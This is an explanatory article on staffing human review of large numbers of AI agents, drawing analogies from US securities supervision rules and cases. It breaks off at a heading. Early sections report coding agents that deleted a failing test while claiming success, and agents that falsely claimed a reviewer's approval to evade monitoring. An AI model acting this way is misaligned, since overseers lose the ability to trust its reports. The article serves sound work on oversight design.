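# How a Few People Can Reasonably Supervise Thousands of AI Agents

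## Why a few people cannot read everything thousands of agents do

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a command line, a web browser or an email account. Companies use agents to write software, process documents and answer customers, and some now run thousands at the same time. Agents sometimes make damaging mistakes, such as deleting files, sending private data to the wrong person or making an unauthorised payment. The usual remedy is human oversight, in which a person watches the work and can step in. Whether this works depends heavily on how much work there is and how many people are watching it.

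### Agents and their transcripts

An agent runs in a loop, whereas a simple chatbot gives one answer to one question. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework written for the Australian government, describes a loop in which the agent plans how to make progress, acts with the tools it has, observes the outcome, and repeats. The planning comes from a large language model, the kind of AI behind a chatbot. Software around the model, called the harness, turns the model's text into real actions and feeds the results back in. Because of the loop, an agent can try another way when one fails, and nobody can list beforehand every action that a supervisor may have to judge.

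A transcript is the record of one agent's task, including the instructions, the agent's written reasoning, its actions and their results. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes what a supervisor has to follow in it: the reasoning, the choice of tools and the settings passed to them, the plans, the exchanges with other software and whatever the agent produces. This material is long and dense, and it arrives faster than a person can read it.

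Reading only an agent's final message does not help much. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) describes a coding agent that was asked to update a set of integration tests, which check that the parts of a program work together. The agent failed to convert one of the tests and deleted it. It mentioned the deletion in its written reasoning, but in its closing message it told the user that the integration tests were converted, with a tick beside the line. Anyone who read only that message would have thought the job was done.

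Zhang studied 8,600 real coding sessions and found that agents severely misrepresented their success in around 2% of them. Severe attempts to evade monitoring, such as falsely claiming that a reviewing agent had approved the work, were about as common. Even a full transcript is limited evidence, because an agent's written reasoning may not match what drove its actions, as in research cited by Mitchell and colleagues.

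### How many agents organisations run

*Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026), an estimate from the research group Epoch AI, counts each continuously running session of a model as one agent. By this convention, a company that has bought a single coding product may be running hundreds of agents, each with its own task and transcript.

Some of the most detailed public figures come from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In September 2026 it published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which proposes a set of public metrics, including one on how well people can oversee agents and intervene in what they do. Batista (2026), in *Claude já lidera 26% da pesquisa de IA da Anthropic*, reports that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at once in August 2026, counting only the internal platform that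 Anthropic uses most. The company has a little over 3,500 employees (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*), so there were roughly eight agents to each employee. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) describes agents delegating dozens of tasks to sub-agents, so the number of transcripts can grow without a person starting any new work.

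Batista reports that Anthropic ran more than a billion agent decisions through its automated checks that August. A person who spent one second on each decision, for six hours a day, would need about 46,000 working days to review them all.

Anthropic is an extreme case. Reid and colleagues consulted online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and startups in mid-2026 and found that businesses were still working out what agents are good for. Most of the agents in use either helped staff with jobs like coding and research or dealt with customers under tight restrictions. But Li and Bye estimate that the chips produced over the next two years could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents on today's best models, though they are not sure demand will keep up.

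By August 2026, Anthropic's interactive agents were working six times as many hours as its employees, according to *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026). Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their own agents produced. A reviewer who didn't set the tasks would need longer, because they would first have to work out what each agent was supposed to do.

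### Six reviewers and 50,000 transcripts

Suppose an insurance company runs 5,000 agents. Some write code, some extract information from claims documents and some draft replies to customers. Each agent finishes ten tasks a day, so the company produces 50,000 transcripts daily. It employs six people to review them.

Suppose a reviewer needs ten minutes to read a transcript properly and can read for six hours a day, leaving the rest of the day for notes, meetings and following up on findings. Each reviewer can then read 36 transcripts a day. Reviewer capacity, the number of items people can examine attentively in a day, is therefore 216 for the whole team, or 0.43% of the total.

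Reading everything would take about 8,300 hours a day, which would require nearly 1,400 reviewers, more than one for every four agents. Even at two minutes a transcript, the six people would read only 1,080 a day, about 2% of the total, and a long coding session may need far more than ten minutes. At ten minutes a transcript, reviewers choosing at random would read one of any given agent's tasks about every 23 working days on average.

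If 2% of the insurer's transcripts contained a severe misstatement of success, a rate based on Zhang's figures, there would be 1,000 such transcripts a day, and six people reading at random would find about four. The real rate could be quite different, since Zhang looked only at coding. The insurer can't do much to increase the 216 transcripts its staff can read each day, but it has far more control over which ones they read and what they do when one looks wrong.

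### Where a person can step in

There are three places to intervene: before an action, while the agent is working, and after the task is over.

The harness can hold an agent at a checkpoint before an action until a person approves it. This is the obvious choice for irreversible actions, such as large payments, because a refusal prevents the harm entirely. But waiting for approval slows the work. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that agents waiting for human input accounted for 80% of the elapsed time in Anthropic's Claude sessions. That figure presumably includes waiting for the next instruction as well as for approval, but in both cases the agent's progress depends on how quickly the person responds. Approvals also take up a lot of attention. If each of the insurer's 50,000 tasks needed just one approval, the six reviewers would have 2.6 seconds for each. People who face a constant stream of requests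 tend to stop looking closely at what they approve, a problem known as approval fatigue.

While agents work, a monitor can check what they do in a person's place. A monitor is an automated check, often itself an AI model, that scores transcripts or actions and flags some for a person to review. Each flagged record or action is called an alert. The agents keep working, and reviewers look only at the alerts. This can stop a problem only if the monitor flags it, a reviewer is free to look, and that reviewer either has the power to halt the agent or can quickly reach someone who does. Passing a matter to someone with the authority and duty to act is called escalation. Reid and colleagues warn that escalation designed for human speeds becomes saturated when agents work at machine speed, and that a failure can spread through a system before anyone intervenes. If the insurer's agent finishes its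 task in fifteen minutes and the alert sits in a queue for forty, the reviewer sees it too late to interrupt the task.

The remaining option is to read the record afterwards, when the reviewer has the whole transcript and no agent is waiting for an answer. Some damage, such as a deleted test, can still be undone, but an email sent to a customer can't. The larger benefit is usually to later tasks. Many agents may run from the same instructions, so a reviewer who finds a fault in one transcript can correct it for all of them, provided someone changes the instructions.

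### Meaningful and nominal oversight

A company can put people at all three points and still have very little control. Mitchell and colleagues point out that having an overseer does not make oversight reliable. They complain that rules and product guidance include instructions to review and double-check but give people almost no means of doing so.

Oversight is meaningful if the reviewer would have noticed a bad action and stopped it. Otherwise it is nominal, and the outcome would have been the same without a reviewer. If the review happens after the action, "stopping" it means containing the damage or preventing a repeat.

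The insurer's reviewer with 2.6 seconds per approval fails this test. So does a reviewer who has a whole hour but sees only the closing message from Zhang's coding agent, because the message doesn't mention the deletion. A reviewer also fails if they spot the deletion but can neither restore the deleted test nor reach anyone who can. This failure is easy to miss because the reviewer did the reading well. Skill matters too. Mitchell and colleagues cite evidence that experienced developers tend to treat an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it will do.

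A clean log doesn't show whether reviewers would have caught a bad action. If they approved every request for a month, the agents might have behaved well, or the reviewers might have clicked yes without reading. One way to find out is a seeded test, in which the company places a known bad item in the review queue and checks whether anyone catches it. By repeating the test often enough with different kinds of bad action, the company can estimate what percentage of each kind its reviewers catch.

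### Catch rate, false alarm rate and precision

Three numbers describe how well a monitor does. Suppose it scores 1,000 transcripts, of which 20 are truly bad.

| | Monitor flags it | Monitor passes it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad transcripts | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Harmless transcripts | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 65 | 935 | 1,000 |

The catch rate is the share of bad items that the monitor flags, here 16 of 20, or 80%. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless items that it flags, here 49 of 980, or 5%. Precision is the share of flagged items that are bad, here 16 of 65, or about 25%, so a reviewer who opens an alert will find nothing wrong about three times out of four.

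Precision depends on how common bad transcripts are, as well as on the monitor. If the same 20 bad transcripts were among 10,000, the same monitor would still flag 16 of them, but it would also flag 499 harmless ones, so precision would drop to about 3%. The reviewer would open about 32 alerts for each real problem. At the insurer, a 5% false alarm rate on 50,000 transcripts would produce close to 2,500 false alerts a day, more than eleven times what the six people can read.

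Reviewers also miss some bad transcripts, so the overall catch rate is the monitor's catch rate multiplied by theirs. If they recognise three in four of the bad transcripts they see, they catch 12 of the original 20, or 60%.

Precision is easy to measure if someone investigates every alert. The catch rate is much harder to measure, because reviewers can't tell the four bad transcripts that the monitor passed from the 931 harmless ones without reading them. To estimate how many bad transcripts were missed, the company has to run seeded tests or have people read some transcripts that raised no alert. These are usually chosen through random review, which means reading a share of records picked by chance.

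### Why securities firms are a useful comparison

US securities firms faced this problem long before there were AI agents. They must supervise what their brokers do and write when advising customers and trading for them. Firms once had to review all of a broker's correspondence with the public, but as the volume grew, regulators in 1998 let them stop reading everything. Firms still had to meet the standard of reasonable supervision, which requires a system designed, staffed and enforced so that it can be expected to prevent and detect violations, though not necessarily all of them. Brokers and agents differ in important ways (the threat of dismissal has no effect on an agent, as Reid and colleagues observe), but in both cases there are too few people to read everything. Regulators have also had to decide, in real cases with real numbers, when a firm read too little, flagged the wrong messages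 or left its alerts unanswered.

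## What US securities rules mean by reasonable supervision

Two bodies police US brokerage firms. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) is the federal agency that enforces securities law. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private organisation that writes and enforces detailed rules for its member firms. It files rule changes with the SEC, which can block them. The U.S. Code's *Registration and regulation of brokers and dealers* requires a brokerage firm to belong to a registered securities association unless it trades only on an exchange it is a member of. For nearly all firms, that association is FINRA.

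### Liability for failing to supervise

In 1964 Congress gave the SEC power to punish firms and their managers for poor supervision, even if they took no part in the wrongdoing. Section 15(b)(4)(E) of the Securities Exchange Act applies to a firm that has "failed reasonably to supervise" someone under its supervision who breaks securities law. The SEC can censure the firm, restrict its business, suspend it for up to a year or revoke its registration. Section 15(b)(6) makes individual supervisors liable in the same way, and the SEC can bar them from the industry.

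Securities law was unusual in making supervisors directly liable for failing to control the people under them. Neither the general law of agency nor company law did so, as Fanto (2021) points out in a law review history of the subject. Fanto attributes the change partly to the growth of large firms with many employees. Head office could no longer see what each broker was doing, so the law put pressure on the supervisors between it and the brokers, especially branch managers.

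A supervisor has a complete defence if two things are true. The firm must have had procedures, and a system for applying them, that one could reasonably expect to prevent and detect the violation "insofar as practicable". The supervisor must also have carried out their own duties under that system, with no reasonable cause to believe that anyone was ignoring it.

Suppose a broker steals from a customer by forging transfer requests. The firm's procedures require the branch manager to phone customers about every transfer above $10,000, and the broker keeps each theft just below that. If the threshold was sensible and the manager made the calls, the manager has a good defence, even though the customer lost money. A manager who skipped the calls can't use the defence, however good the written procedures were, and neither can a manager who made every call but knew that the clerk responsible for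 logging transfers had stopped doing it. A manager without the defence is more exposed, but the SEC must still show that the supervision was unreasonable. A red flag, meaning a sign of possible misconduct that a supervisor must look into, also makes it hard to claim that there was no cause for concern, as it did for executives at Salomon Brothers.

The words "insofar as practicable" allow for some misses, and they also mean that what the standard requires can change as tools improve. When only a person could check a message, a large firm could not practicably check them all. Software can now score every message, so a firm that relies on a small sample may find it harder to argue that it could not have done more.

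### What Rule 3110 requires

The statute does not specify what a good supervisory system contains. FINRA's *3110. Supervision*, which contains Rule 3110 and official notes on applying it, is more specific. Every firm must have a supervisory system "reasonably designed to achieve compliance" with securities law and FINRA's rules, and final responsibility rests with the firm. Unlike Section 15(b)(4)(E), which applies only after a supervised person has broken the law, Rule 3110 allows FINRA to charge a firm for a defective system even if no broker has exploited the defect.

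Firms must put their procedures in writing, keep them up to date and enforce them. Each broker must have an assigned supervisor. Each line of business must have a principal, a person registered with FINRA to supervise who has the authority to do it. The firm must make reasonable efforts to check that its supervisors have the right training or experience. It also keeps a list of who held each post and when, so it is usually clear after a failure who was responsible for supervision.

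Supervisors may not supervise their own work, report to the people they supervise, or depend on those people for their pay or their job. A one-person firm can't comply, so FINRA allows exceptions for very small firms and the most senior executives. A firm that uses an exception must document why it needs one and how the arrangement still amounts to proper supervision. Firms must also guard against subtler conflicts, such as a manager who is lenient with a broker because of the revenue the broker brings in. At the insurer with 5,000 agents, a programmer who launched a coding agent and wants to ship its work by Friday would have much the same conflict when reviewing that work.

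The rules require a principal to review every transaction in the firm's securities business, but an official note permits risk-based review, in which the firm concentrates on the areas with the most numerous and most dangerous violations and doesn't examine each trade in detail. For messages, firms must have procedures for finding customer complaints, instructions, and messages on subjects that other rules single out for review. How much else they read depends on their own assessment of the risk. If they let some letters and emails go out unread, they must train staff in the procedures, document the training, and check that staff follow the procedures.

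Firms must keep a record of each review that identifies the reviewer, the message, the date and anything the firm did about a significant problem. FINRA also says that "merely opening a communication is not sufficient review," which rules out clicking through the queue, the easiest way to fake oversight. But Rule 3110 doesn't require firms to test reviewers by planting problem messages, so a firm could have perfect records even if its reviewers miss nearly everything.

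A principal may delegate some of the reading to unregistered staff, but remains responsible for it and must take reasonable steps to check that they are doing it properly. A company that has a monitor read its transcripts is delegating in much the same way. If the company followed FINRA's approach, a specific person would be responsible for what the monitor missed and would need evidence of how well the monitor works.

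The closest Rule 3110 comes to a workload limit is a presumption that a principal in charge of an office with important functions, such as approving new accounts, will not be in charge of a second one. A firm that wants an exception must consider whether the principal has "the capacity and time" to supervise everyone at each location. It must also consider whether the principal sells to customers, how far apart the offices are, how many people work there, how complicated the products are, how much business the offices do and whether anyone has a disciplinary history. It must then write down why it thinks the arrangement is reasonable, and FINRA may disagree.

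The note sets no maximum number of brokers or messages, and it deals with physical offices, so it applies to agents only by analogy. Following it would still be useful for the insurer. Someone would have to write down how many transcripts each reviewer is responsible for and why that number is manageable, and 2.6 seconds per approval would be hard to justify.

### How firms choose what to read

Email had made reading everything too difficult, so in 1998 regulators dropped that duty and let firms design review procedures to suit their own business. *Regulatory Notice 07-59* (2007) sets out what FINRA expects of those procedures.

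FINRA had published a draft in June 2007 and received 16 letters about it. One commenter feared that firms would have to review every internal message, and FINRA replied that it wasn't asking for that. Another wanted firms to be free to leave out text messages, because surveillance systems generally couldn't capture them. FINRA refused because it held that the duty to supervise depends on a message's content and recipients, whatever the technology. If a firm can't supervise and keep the messages from a device or service, it should forbid staff to use it for business with the public. For a company running agents, the equivalent would be to withhold any tool whose use leaves no record.

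A firm can select messages for review with a lexicon, a list of words and phrases that flag any message containing them. FINRA wants the list to fit the firm's size, business and customers, and to include industry jargon and foreign languages where necessary. The firm should keep the list confidential, since a broker who knows the words can avoid them. It should also check periodically that the system works, even if it bought the system from a vendor.

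The software should be able to ignore standard disclaimers. If every email ends with a disclaimer that the firm does not guarantee results, a lexicon containing "guarantee" will flag them all. Agents could easily cause the same problem. If the insurer's standing instructions to each agent include "never delete customer files," a search for "delete" will flag all 50,000 transcripts a day.

Firms do not have to review every message that the lexicon flags. They may leave some alerts unread if they decide in advance which ones matter and keep the reasons with their written procedures. This helps firms with limited staff, but it doesn't excuse a backlog that nobody got round to reviewing. Deciding what to flag is a separate difficulty, and it caused trouble for the brokerage firm Raymond James.

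The other method is random review, for which FINRA sets no minimum percentage. The amount reviewed must be reasonable given the size of the firm, the nature of its business, its customers and the circumstances of individual employees. A firm can set one percentage for a whole branch, with a sample that includes emails from each person there, or set a separate percentage for each person. FINRA suggests that a broker with a disciplinary history may warrant a higher percentage.

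The insurer could vary its review rates in the same way. Suppose 500 of its agents can make payments, and they produce 5,000 of the day's 50,000 transcripts. If the six reviewers spent half of their 216 daily readings on those agents, they would read about 2.2% of those agents' transcripts and 0.24% of the rest. Whether either rate is high enough depends on what reviewers can learn from a random sample. That was a problem for another firm, Wilson-Davis.

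FINRA encourages firms to combine methods because each has weaknesses. In 2007, lexicon searches couldn't read encrypted files, password-protected files or text in images, and a determined broker could avoid the suspicious words. Random review can catch such messages because it doesn't depend on their wording, although a small sample is unlikely to include them. A firm that lacks confidence in its lexicon should consider adding random review, as well as a concentrated search of one person's email after an event such as a customer complaint or a worrying audit. Modern monitors have narrowed some of these gaps because they can read images and recognize paraphrases, but deliberate evasion remains a problem, as the coding agents in Zhang's study showed.

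Whatever the method, FINRA expects firms to tell reviewers which issues to raise and to be able to show that the reviewers have enough knowledge, experience and training. If a reviewer can't read the language of an email, someone independent has to interpret it. Firms that delegate reviews must also have an escalation protocol, so that a junior reviewer who finds a problem knows which supervisor or department to take it to.

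Firms should also set time limits for finishing reviews. FINRA sets no specific deadline, but it tells firms to consider how quickly a review loses its value in their kind of business. A firm that mainly serves ordinary customers may need to review more often than one that deals only with institutions. For agents, the limit could be very short. A reviewer who wants to interrupt a fifteen-minute task has less than fifteen minutes, while one looking for faults in the standing instructions can reasonably take a day or two.

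FINRA warns that the notice is not a safe harbour, so a firm can follow it and still face charges. The notice lists factors to weigh but gives no figures on how many violations lexicons or random samples find, so a compliance officer can't tell from it whether reading 1% of emails is enough.

### Changes proposed in 2025 and 2026

FINRA has been reconsidering its supervision rules, and much of that work concerns office inspections. According to FINRA's *Report on June Meeting* (2026), its board approved a proposal to make permanent a pilot programme that lets firms inspect offices remotely. Another proposal would allow longer gaps between inspections of some smaller locations. Shaw (2026), in *FINRA moves to make remote inspections permanent for brokerages*, reports that the pilot is due to end on 30 June 2027 and that the permanent version needs the SEC's approval. Neither proposal would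 change how firms review messages. None of the ten most recent filings in the SEC's *Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) Rulemaking*, dated 15 October to 23 November 2026, mentions Rule 3110 in its description.

FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 26-14* (2026), a proposal from July, matters more for AI. Rule 2210 currently requires a principal to approve most "retail communications" before a firm uses them. These are written messages, such as advertisements, to more than 25 ordinary customers within 30 days. The proposal would replace this blanket requirement with risk-based review. Firms would decide which kinds of message need approval in advance, based on factors such as the complexity of the product, the experience of whoever prepared the message and any past problems. They would have to train staff, check whether the procedures work, and keep evidence of the training and the checks.

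FINRA's reasons resemble those of 1998. It says that prior approval is hard to apply to some AI-generated messages, and that their potential speed and volume make it harder. It also accepts that AI tools for communications can be part of a reasonable supervisory system, provided firms have "vetted, tested and monitored" them. The standards for what a message may contain would stay the same, and firms would remain fully responsible for meeting them. The comment period closed on 11 September 2026, and the proposal is not in force.

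The same notice contains a rare example of a regulator using a measured failure rate to decide when a check should happen. Firms must currently send FINRA any retail communication containing their own performance rankings of certain investment funds at least ten business days before using it. From 2023 to 2025, FINRA received 1,315 of these and found that 176, about 13%, did not comply. FINRA considers that rate relatively low and would let firms file up to ten business days after first use. The tolerable rate depends on how much harm a mistake does and whether anyone can undo it. A firm can withdraw a misleading ranking, although some customers may already have relied on it. An insurer would presumably not accept agents that got 13% of payments wrong, because it may never recover a payment to the wrong account.

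### What FINRA has said about AI agents

FINRA says its existing rules apply to AI as they do to any other technology. It first discussed the risks of agents in its annual oversight report for 2026, released on 9 December 2025, according to Debevoise's *FINRA's 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025). The relevant chapter, FINRA's *GenAI*, lists several risks. An agent may act without human approval or beyond its authority, mishandle sensitive data, or lack the specialist knowledge that a task needs. Its multi-step reasoning can be hard to trace afterwards. A badly designed reward could also lead it to make decisions that harm investors.

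FINRA briefly advises that firms may wish to consider how to monitor what an agent can access, where to put a person in the loop, how to track the agent's actions and how to restrict them. It is a little more specific about generative AI in general, mentioning storing prompts and outputs, recording which version of a model the firm used and when, and having people regularly check outputs for errors and bias. A firm that uses AI in its supervision may also consider how accurate and reliable the model is.

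In *Emerging Trend in GenAI* (January 2026), Ruppert, FINRA's chief regulatory operations officer, described six types of agent that firms were beginning to explore. They talk to users, write software, automate office work, detect fraud, watch for market manipulation and money laundering, or execute trades. Ruppert observed that agents lack the tacit knowledge of human employees and may not be as transparent or predictable as traditional supervision assumes. These differences matter because FINRA's rules were built around people. But the post ends with a disclaimer that it creates no new requirements or interpretations of existing ones.

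Neither publication contains a sampling rate, a maximum number of agents per supervisor, a time limit for answering alerts or a minimum catch rate for monitors. FINRA also doesn't say whether each agent needs a named supervisor, as each broker does. A firm with 5,000 agents must work this out from rules written for human workers.

Those rules don't fit AI agents perfectly. Section 15(b)(4)(E) concerns the supervision of "another person" who breaks the law, and Rule 3110 concerns "associated persons", broadly the people who work for the firm. An AI agent is probably neither. If an agent sent customers a misleading email, FINRA would more likely charge the firm with breaking the rules on communications, or with failing to supervise the employee who deployed the agent. FINRA holds firms responsible for their communications whether a human or AI generated them.

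European Union law addresses human oversight of AI more directly. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, resist the tendency to trust it too much, override its output and stop it. FINRA's rules deal mainly with a firm's staff and procedures, whereas Article 14 deals mainly with what the product allows an overseer to do. Another article requires companies that use these systems to assign oversight to competent people with the authority to act. Like FINRA, the EU sets no general workload or sampling rate. Article 14 does not apply yet because an amending regulation postponed several of the Act's deadlines. That regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus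 on AI*. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for standalone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those embedded in products.

### How much weight a settled case can bear

The rules contain few numbers, so the best place to look for numbers is in enforcement cases. Most end in settlements. To settle an SEC administrative case, the firm signs an offer containing the agreed terms, and if the SEC accepts it, those terms go into a public order. The SEC's *Rescission of Policy Regarding Denials in Settlements of Enforcement Actions* (2026) explains that the agency usually doesn't require an admission. FINRA's usual settlement document, a letter of acceptance, waiver and consent, works similarly.

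When the SEC settles a case, it gives up the chance to obtain findings of fact and conclusions of law. No judge hears the firm's side or decides whether its supervision was reasonable. The order binds the firm that agreed to it but sets no binding precedent for others. Firms settle for reasons other than guilt, including legal costs and the risk of a worse result, so some may have accepted charges they could have beaten.

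From 1972 until May 2026, firms that settled with the SEC also had to promise not to deny the allegations in public. A firm's silence about an SEC order during those years is therefore weak evidence that it agreed with the order. The SEC will not enforce the promises that firms have already made, and it knew of no case in which it had ever tried to reopen a settlement because of a denial. Katten's *A Major Change in SEC Enforcement Settlements* treated it as an open question whether FINRA would make a similar change.

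Some supervisors contest their penalties. The SEC imposed a $310,000 penalty on Matthew Collins for failing to supervise a subordinate, and Collins took the case to a federal appeals court in 2013. But according to Judge Williams's opinion for the court, Collins argued that the penalty was arbitrary and excessive. Even a contested case may therefore provide little guidance on how many messages a supervisor should read.

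Settled orders are still useful if one separates the facts from the judgement. Details such as the number of alerts or the size of the review team are probably reliable, because they often come from the firm's own records and the firm can object before it signs, though nobody has tested them in court. The conclusion that the supervision was unreasonable is the regulator's opinion. A court could disagree, but the opinion matters in practice because the same regulator will inspect the next firm.

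The cases are also one-sided, because regulators publish orders against firms whose supervision they found inadequate but rarely describe a firm that did enough. If FINRA penalises a firm for reading 0.5% of its emails, a competitor reading 2% can't conclude that 2% is enough. The penalised firm may have been reading the wrong emails or ignoring what it found in them, in which case reading a higher percentage would not have helped.

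## Salomon Brothers and the duty to act on a warning

In April 1991, Paul Mozer, the head of government bond trading at the New York brokerage firm Salomon Brothers, confessed to his boss that he had submitted a false bid for $3.15 billion of US Treasury notes. Within a week, four senior executives knew about the bid. None of them investigated Mozer or restricted what he could do, and he submitted two more false bids. The SEC's *In the Matter of John H. Gutfreund, Thomas W. Strauss* (1992), a settled order combined with an investigative report, describes what each executive knew and whom each expected to act.

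### False bids in Treasury auctions

The US Treasury borrows money by auctioning notes and bonds. Salomon, at Mozer's direction, had been bidding for far more than the total amount on sale, so from July 1990 the Treasury limited each bidder to 35% of an auction at any one yield, or rate of return.

On 21 February 1991 the Treasury auctioned $9 billion of five-year notes. Salomon bid for $3.15 billion in its own name, exactly 35% of the auction. Mozer also submitted bids of the same size in the names of two customers, Quantum Fund and Mercury Asset Management, who knew nothing about them. The Treasury filled 54% of each bid, so Salomon ended up with $5.1 billion of the notes, or 56.7% of the auction. To hide this, Mozer had a clerk write tickets for fictitious sales to the two customers and back again. He also told the clerk to withhold the confirmations Salomon would normally have sent them.

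Mozer's deception came to light through a coincidence. S.G. Warburg, a sister company of Mercury, had bid for $100 million in the same auction at the same yield, and officials at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York noticed that the two related firms seemed to have exceeded the limit together. The Treasury, unaware that the Mercury bid was false, wrote to Mercury in April that it would treat the two firms as one bidder in future, and sent Mozer a copy. Mozer told a director at Mercury that a clerk had made an error, asked him to keep the matter confidential, and then went to his own boss.

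### What four executives did with the warning

On 24 April Mozer showed the letter to John Meriwether, his direct supervisor, and admitted that the Mercury bid was false. He said he had never done such a thing before or since, although he had submitted a second false bid in the same auction. Meriwether told him that his conduct was career-threatening and reported it to Thomas Strauss, the firm's president. The next morning Meriwether and Strauss met Donald Feuerstein, the chief legal officer, and a few days later all three met John Gutfreund, the chairman and chief executive. Feuerstein said the bid was a criminal act and that the firm should tell the government, even though the law probably didn't require it. The group decided to tell the New York Fed.

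Nobody at either meeting discussed investigating Mozer, disciplining him or limiting his work. Meriwether believed that once he had told Strauss, he had no further responsibility unless someone gave him instructions. Strauss expected Meriwether and Feuerstein to do whatever was necessary. Feuerstein thought the government would tell Salomon how to investigate once it knew about the bid. Gutfreund assumed that the others would handle it.

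On 25 April, the day of the first meeting, Mozer inflated another customer's bid by $1 billion. On 22 May he added $500 million to a third customer's. In mid-May Feuerstein urged Gutfreund and Strauss to report the February bid, and he pressed Gutfreund again in early June. Gutfreund thought the bid was a minor aberration and not a high priority. On 10 June he met Treasury officials about Salomon's part in the May auction, which had attracted press attention, but didn't mention the February bid.

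In July, after government inquiries, Salomon hired a law firm to investigate only the May auction. Feuerstein told the lawyers about the February bid on 12 July, and they widened their search. Within about three weeks they had found the second false bid from the same February auction and others from December and early February. Salomon told the government on 9 August, 107 days after Mozer's confession. The SEC alleged ten false bids totaling $15.5 billion in nine auctions, and Salomon and its parent company paid $290 million to settle.

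The executives could hardly have completed an investigation before the auction on 25 April, but they could have barred Mozer from submitting customer bids that morning, before they knew more about what he had done. By the May auction, they had had four weeks to investigate, longer than the lawyers later needed to find most of the false bids.

### What the SEC expected of the executives

The SEC held that supervisors who learn of serious misconduct must find out what happened and whether there has been more of it. While they investigate, they must watch the person involved more closely and limit what he can do. They can't rely on an employee's unverified word. If several supervisors are involved, they must assign each part of the response to a specific person.

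At Salomon, this would have meant having someone question the clerk and read the paperwork from the February auction, which would have exposed the second false bid and the fictitious sales. The executives could also have taken Mozer off customer bids or had someone confirm each bid with the customer. They had the power to limit him, since in late June Strauss and Gutfreund told him not to bid aggressively in the next auction because of the press attention.

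The SEC said Meriwether was right to go to Strauss promptly, but it held that he was still responsible for supervising Mozer until someone told him to stop. Strauss should have checked whether anyone was acting, and Gutfreund, as chief executive, had the ultimate duty to make sure that someone acted. The statutory defence didn't help the three men because Salomon had no adequate procedures for catching such bids. They settled without admitting or denying the findings. Gutfreund paid $100,000 and agreed never again to serve as chairman or chief executive of a securities firm. Strauss paid $75,000 and was suspended for six months, and Meriwether paid $50,000 and was suspended for three.

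### When a lawyer becomes a supervisor

Feuerstein's position was less clear, because he wasn't Mozer's boss. The SEC didn't charge him, but it used his case to explain when legal and compliance staff count as supervisors. They do if, in the circumstances of the case, they have enough responsibility or power to influence what the employee in question does; holding the job isn't enough. Feuerstein met this test because the other executives had brought him in to help decide how to respond, and because he had directed the firm's response to earlier misconduct. The SEC said someone in his position should make sure there is an investigation, recommend limits on the employee, and check that management adopts them or something equally good. If management does nothing, the options include going to the board, resigning and telling regulators.

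In 2009 the SEC applied this test to Theodore Urban, the general counsel of Ferris Baker Watts, a regional brokerage firm. Between 2003 and 2005 Stephen Glantz, one of the firm's highest-earning brokers, defrauded customers and manipulated the price of a stock. Several managers were supposed to supervise him. The branch manager thought the head of institutional sales was watching some of the accounts, but Glantz testified that this man had refused to supervise him. Louis Akers, the domineering head of retail sales, had helped recruit Glantz and protected him.

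Compliance staff raised concerns within five months of Glantz's arrival. Urban spoke to the managers, who assured him that they would supervise Glantz properly but failed to do so. In December 2004 compliance staff learned that Glantz's customers knew little about the trades in their accounts, and within days Urban recommended firing him. Akers refused and promised to supervise Glantz personally, but he did not.

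In the SEC's *In the Matter of Theodore W. Urban* (2010), administrative law judge Brenda Murray found that Urban was Glantz's supervisor even though he had none of the usual powers over brokers. Her reasons were that colleagues treated his legal opinions as authoritative and that he had dealt with Glantz on behalf of the firm's credit committee. Murray accepted that the Salomon test, taken literally, would give Glantz a great many supervisors. But she found that Urban had supervised Glantz reasonably, because he had no reason to distrust the senior managers who gave him assurances, and going over Akers's head would have been futile. The chief executive deferred to Akers on retail matters, and the board followed the chief executive.

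The argument from futility is uncomfortable because it means that the worse a firm is, the less its lawyer has to do. The SEC's enforcement staff argued that Urban should have gone to the board and, if it did nothing, resigned and told regulators. The commissioners never resolved the question, because three of the five took no part in the appeal and the other two disagreed with each other. The SEC's *In the Matter of Theodore W. Urban* (2012) therefore dismissed the case and left Murray's decision without legal effect.

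Murray had called Urban the only person in the firm's management who tried to deal with Glantz, yet Urban lost work and professional reputation because of the case. InvestmentNews' *Lawyer who spotted broker fraud rewarded with SEC ordeal* (2012) quotes Daniel Gallagher, one of the commissioners who took no part in the appeal, on the "dangerous dilemma" for compliance staff: they may become liable for misconduct if they step in to stop it, but may escape liability if they keep their distance. The New York City Bar Association (2023) also warned that the risk of liability can discourage compliance officers from acting appropriately and even drive them out of the job. The incentive to hold back is real, but neither source measured how often people did so, so the size of the effect is unknown.

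SEC staff tried to reduce the uncertainty with *Frequently Asked Questions about Liability of Compliance and Legal Personnel at Broker-Dealers* (2013), which explains that giving advice or sitting on a committee doesn't by itself make someone a supervisor. Compliance staff should still tell the direct supervisors about red flags, follow up, and go higher if necessary. But the guidance isn't binding, and whether someone counts as a supervisor still depends on the facts of each case, including whether the person should have known that they had the authority to prevent the violation.

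One of the insurer's six transcript reviewers could face a similar dilemma if they see a claims agent sending odd messages to a customer. If nobody has said who should handle such problems, the reviewer may reasonably fear that raising this one will make them responsible for whatever the agent does next. The insurer can remove much of that fear by assigning responsibility in advance and promising not to punish anyone for pausing an agent in good faith.

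### 130 alerts, all marked compliant

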